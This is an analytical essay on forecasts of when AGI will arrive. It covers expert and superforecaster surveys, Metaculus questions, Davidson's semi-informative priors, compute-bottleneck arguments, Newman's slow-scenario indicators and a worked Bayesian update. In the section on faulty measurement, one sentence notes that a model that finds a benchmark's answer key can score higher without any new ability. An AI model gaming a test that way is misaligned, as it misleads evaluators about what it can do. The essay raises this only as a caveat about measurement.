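To get a probability of slow progress from a forecast, one needs a cut-off date, a definition of AGI and any condition attached to the date. The condition is easy to miss. Some surveys ask whether AGI will arrive before a final date, then ask when it will arrive if it does. In that case

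P(AGI after the cut-off, or never) = 1 − a × b

where a is the chance that AGI arrives before the final date, and b is the chance that it arrives by the cut-off if it arrives before the final date at all.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

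For a cut-off at the end of 2039, the chance of a slow path is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 80%. The same calculation gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median date falls in the late 2050s. These figures are only approximate, because the two median answers may come from different people.

The institute's definition is also strict. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must then agree that such a system exists, and the AI effect could delay that agreement. A system that matched an ordinary competent worker at everything would not qualify, so the experts would presumably put the chance of AGI in the usual sense by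 2039 above 20%, though the survey doesn't show how far above.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). When the question was about automating every job, the median was 2116, according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. A job is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers did not have a settled view of when AGI would arrive.

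Forecasts on the website Metaculus are much earlier. In July 2026 they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on more than 1,500 forecasters. To count as weakly general, a system has to pass a fixed set of language, exam and video-game tests. The second question requires harder tests, including assembling a model car. A system could pass either set and still be unable to do most jobs.

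| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass language, exam and game tests | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder tests, some of them physical | None | 2032 |
| AI researchers, tasks | Outperform people at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | Most of the institute's panel agrees AGI exists | AGI before 2100 | 2047 |
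| Experts | The same | AGI before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, jobs | Every job can be automated | No major disruption to science | 2116 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting fast progress, predicts when an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. But in April 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave an 80% range for a similar milestone of 2026 to beyond 2050, which leaves about a 10% chance that even automated programming takes more than 25 years. AGI would probably take longer, since programs are unusually easy to check.

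### What the slow, moderate and rapid shares mean

Karger and colleagues also asked people to divide their probability among three descriptions of AI in 2030.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts give the slow scenario a probability of about 38%. In that scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, complete half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes. It has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

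These shares don't measure the probability of a late AGI. Respondents had to pick the best match, and no option was slower than "slow", so the 38.6% includes both a complete halt in 2026 and several more years of useful gains. The moderate scenario could also be part of a slow path, since AI that did week-long programming jobs in 2030 might still be decades from doing nearly all cognitive work.

The institute had used similar scenarios in 2025, but it asked forecasters to predict what share of its panel would choose each one in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 51% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will. The most likely share is then 100%, although the chance of rapid progress is only 51%. The institute corrected its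 description of the results.

A question in the 2026 survey about AI's social impact comes closer to measuring the chance that AI progress fizzles. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as "the technology of the century", such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would be as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter even more. That leaves 30% for a smaller impact, which could result from weak AI or slow adoption.

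### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have recently underestimated progress on some short-range questions. In spring 2026, the institute's experts expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, and Naam's figure for the same model is four hours. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have passed eight hours in autumn 2026.

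Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that forecasters don't always make this mistake. The median forecasts it reviewed were about right for tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for computer use and software engineering. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters ignored the existing trend because they expected the test to be hard.

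Longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The 2026 survey implies more than 40% by 2050, although the question was different.

This is some reason to shift the experts' dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. Benchmarks mostly cover work that a computer can score, where AI has improved fastest, and an expert who was wrong about mathematics tests may still be right about management or law. Some forecasts of AGI itself, such as Herbert Simon's in 1960, have also been too early. The reader who quoted the 2116 date warns that company executives have strong incentives to predict AGI soon. That is a fair reason to give the executives' dates less weight than their evidence.

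### What seventy years without AGI imply

Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ignore current systems and use only the history of AI research. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much work has gone into AI and that AGI does not yet exist.

A classic method for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, the rule gave AI's founders a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for so ambitious a project. Davidson's version starts lower:

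chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets v to 1. For one-year trials, he favours a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. He bases this range on rough comparisons with other ambitious technologies, and he calls the comparisons weak.

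By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI. The chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%, compared with 0.33% at the start. Seventy years of failure therefore lower the estimate by only about a fifth. When v is 1, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, this gives 16/379, or Davidson's 4%. From the end of 2026, it gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

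The result rises when trials measure research effort instead of time. In one version, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. In another, it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would fit into a few years. Davidson's estimates for AGI by the end of 2036, made in 2021, were:

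| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He then combined the versions and included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. These estimates would make a slow path very likely.

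Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson's framework treats AGI development as a sequence of trials that each either succeed or fail. A reader of the LessWrong copy objects that AGI research had no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson had already answered that the trials need not be real, because the method needs only a reasonable spread of belief over how much effort AGI will take. But the first-trial probability affects the estimate more than any other input, and there is little data to set it.

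The estimate also leaves out everything AI can already do. Davidson intended it as a starting point for people to update, and someone who has seen models prove theorems and write most of a company's code should give AGI by 2036 a much higher chance than 8%. The framework is more useful for judging how strongly the lack of AGI so far counts against its arriving soon. A sceptic who thinks AGI is centuries away needs a reason beyond researchers' failure to build it since 1956.

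### Why AGI might come by about 2030 or much later

If each increase in compute brings its own chance of AGI, the chance per year falls when compute grows more slowly. 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the next few years are unusually important. Its argument has four steps:

1. Recent progress has depended on rapid growth in compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency.
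2. This growth will probably meet bottlenecks by about 2030.
3. After that, progress could become much slower.
4. AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in any one year before the bottlenecks than in any one year after them.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of producing AGI, and effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030. Spending then stops growing, which slows progress to about 30% of its earlier rate, as in the flat-budget example.

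| By the end of | Chance in that year if AGI has not arrived | Total chance if growth slows after 2030 | Total chance if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 2035 | 3% | 44% | 61% |
| 2040 | 3% | 52% | 77% |
| 2050 | 3% | 65% | 92% |

The second column assumes that growth slows, so someone still waiting at the end of 2030 would have an even chance of waiting at least another 22 years, until about 2052. If growth continued, the same person would have an even chance of waiting less than seven years. Failure by 2030 would suggest that the original 10% was too high, which would lengthen the expected wait further.

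Toby Ord expects the slowdown to begin sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is that developers have used up an easy source of growth. They at first spent little compute on reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount many times at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of a training budget, multiplying its compute again means multiplying nearly the whole budget. Because his prediction starts in 2027, events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute his date.

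The weakest step in the 2030 argument is the assumption that progress will keep depending on the same inputs. If AI systems take over AI research, better algorithms might replace some of the missing compute. The 18 forecasters in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 unlikely, but such a small group is weak evidence about expert opinion as a whole.

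The slowdown could also be gradual. Companies would still be opening data centres they had ordered years earlier, and researchers might need several years to work out how to use them. Whitfill and colleagues project that slower growth in compute would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, a much shorter wait than 22 years. Their milestone is less demanding than AGI, but the comparison shows that a late arrival depends on AGI still being several large steps away in 2030.

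The steps may also not be equally likely to succeed. If today's systems lack one important idea, more compute may do little until someone finds it, and the yearly chance of success would depend more on the number and ability of researchers. The argument therefore gives good reason to push expected dates back considerably if AGI has not been built by the early 2030s. It is less convincing as a reason to expect AGI before then, because that conclusion depends almost entirely on the chance one assigns to each step.

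### Newman's slow scenario and indicators

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, describes what a slow path would look like up close in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including new jobs.

In his slow scenario, making models larger brings diminishing gains, and reasoning models improve mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers. Agents lose track of their plans, fall for scams and struggle to find the information they need. Pundits are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" after 2030. AI makes researchers looking for new methods about twice as fast, but it doesn't find the breakthroughs itself, and those arrive only every few years. Investment pauses, but there is no full AI winter. By 2035 AI is at least as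 much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not drastically changed how the world works.

Newman's indicators of the fast path include:

- Reasoning methods that work on tasks without clear right answers.
- Agents that keep to a plan for hours, resist trickery and get wide use beyond early adopters.
- Capital spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models, preferably in continuous learning or access to outside knowledge.

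He expected to see most of these by the end of 2026 if AGI was only a few years away. Capital spending easily met his expectation, and math scores rose far beyond what his slow scenario allowed. Agents became useful in programming and spread among large firms. But the best model scored only 12% on the long professional assignments in GDPx, and OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety concerns. Models still had no proven way to keep learning on the job. Progress so far falls between his slow and fast scenarios.

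### Telling the causes of a slowdown apart

Newman gives few numbers. Without thresholds, almost any disappointing month could count as the start of a slowdown. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary, but readers could check each one against public data.

| Explanation | Sign and threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | For 12 months, no new model clearly beats the previous best on new, difficult tasks in at least two independent tests | Not met: the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in under six months |
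| AI winter | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend under $120 billion a quarter for a year, and fewer people enter the field | Not met: they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter |
| Slow adoption | The best systems keep improving, but the share of US firms using AI rises by less than 10 percentage points a year | Met: it was rising by about six points a year |
| Failure of measurement | The top of the 95% range for the best model's time horizon is more than five times the bottom | Met for Claude Opus 4.6: 5 to 66 hours |

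The winter threshold is about two-thirds of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. If their spending fell below it for a year, that would be only a warning, since a winter has to last three years. The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 would not count, because it did not reduce the spending.

Slow adoption can look like a plateau in AI capability to anyone who follows economic statistics. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that capability grows faster than people put it to use. Companies have to expand city by city and clear one regulation after another before people can use what already works.

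Economic growth is a particularly poor test of whether AI progress is slow. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 2.5% a year for 2025–2029 overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, where the median range was 1.2% to 5.5%. A year of ordinary growth would therefore be compatible with very fast AI progress. According to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some of the economists also cited the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity. Their forecasts for the economy in 2050 differed mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

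Faulty measurement can hide progress or the lack of it. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier can hardly rise above 97.6%, so a flat line there would show only that the test had become too easy. A model that finds the answer key can score higher without any new ability. The remedy is to write new tasks. If the next models do better on them, flat scores on the old test were due to the test rather than a lack of progress.

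### One update worked through

Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(sign if there is a plateau) / P(sign if there is no plateau)

One sign of a plateau would be a best GDPx score still below 25% at the end of 2027. That threshold is about double the best score in late 2026. An observer might start with a 20% chance that AI will have entered a plateau by then, and think that such a low score has an 85% chance of occurring in a plateau and a 20% chance otherwise. All three probabilities are illustrative. The low score would be 4.25 times as likely in a plateau, so seeing it would raise the observer's odds of a plateau from 1:4 to 4.25:4, or a probability of about 52%.

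A score of 25% or more would lower the probability of a plateau from 20% to about 4%. A score that high would be stronger evidence than a lower one, because it would be rare in a plateau.

The size of the change depends on how much the observer trusts the test. Safety filters lowered some GDPx results in 2026, and an eight-hour limit could cut off a model that would have finished in ten hours. If such problems doubled the chance of a low score without a plateau, from 20% to 40%, a low score would raise the probability of a plateau only to about 35%. A second low score would add less evidence than the first if the benchmark had the same filters or time limits. A low score on new tasks without those restrictions would add much more.
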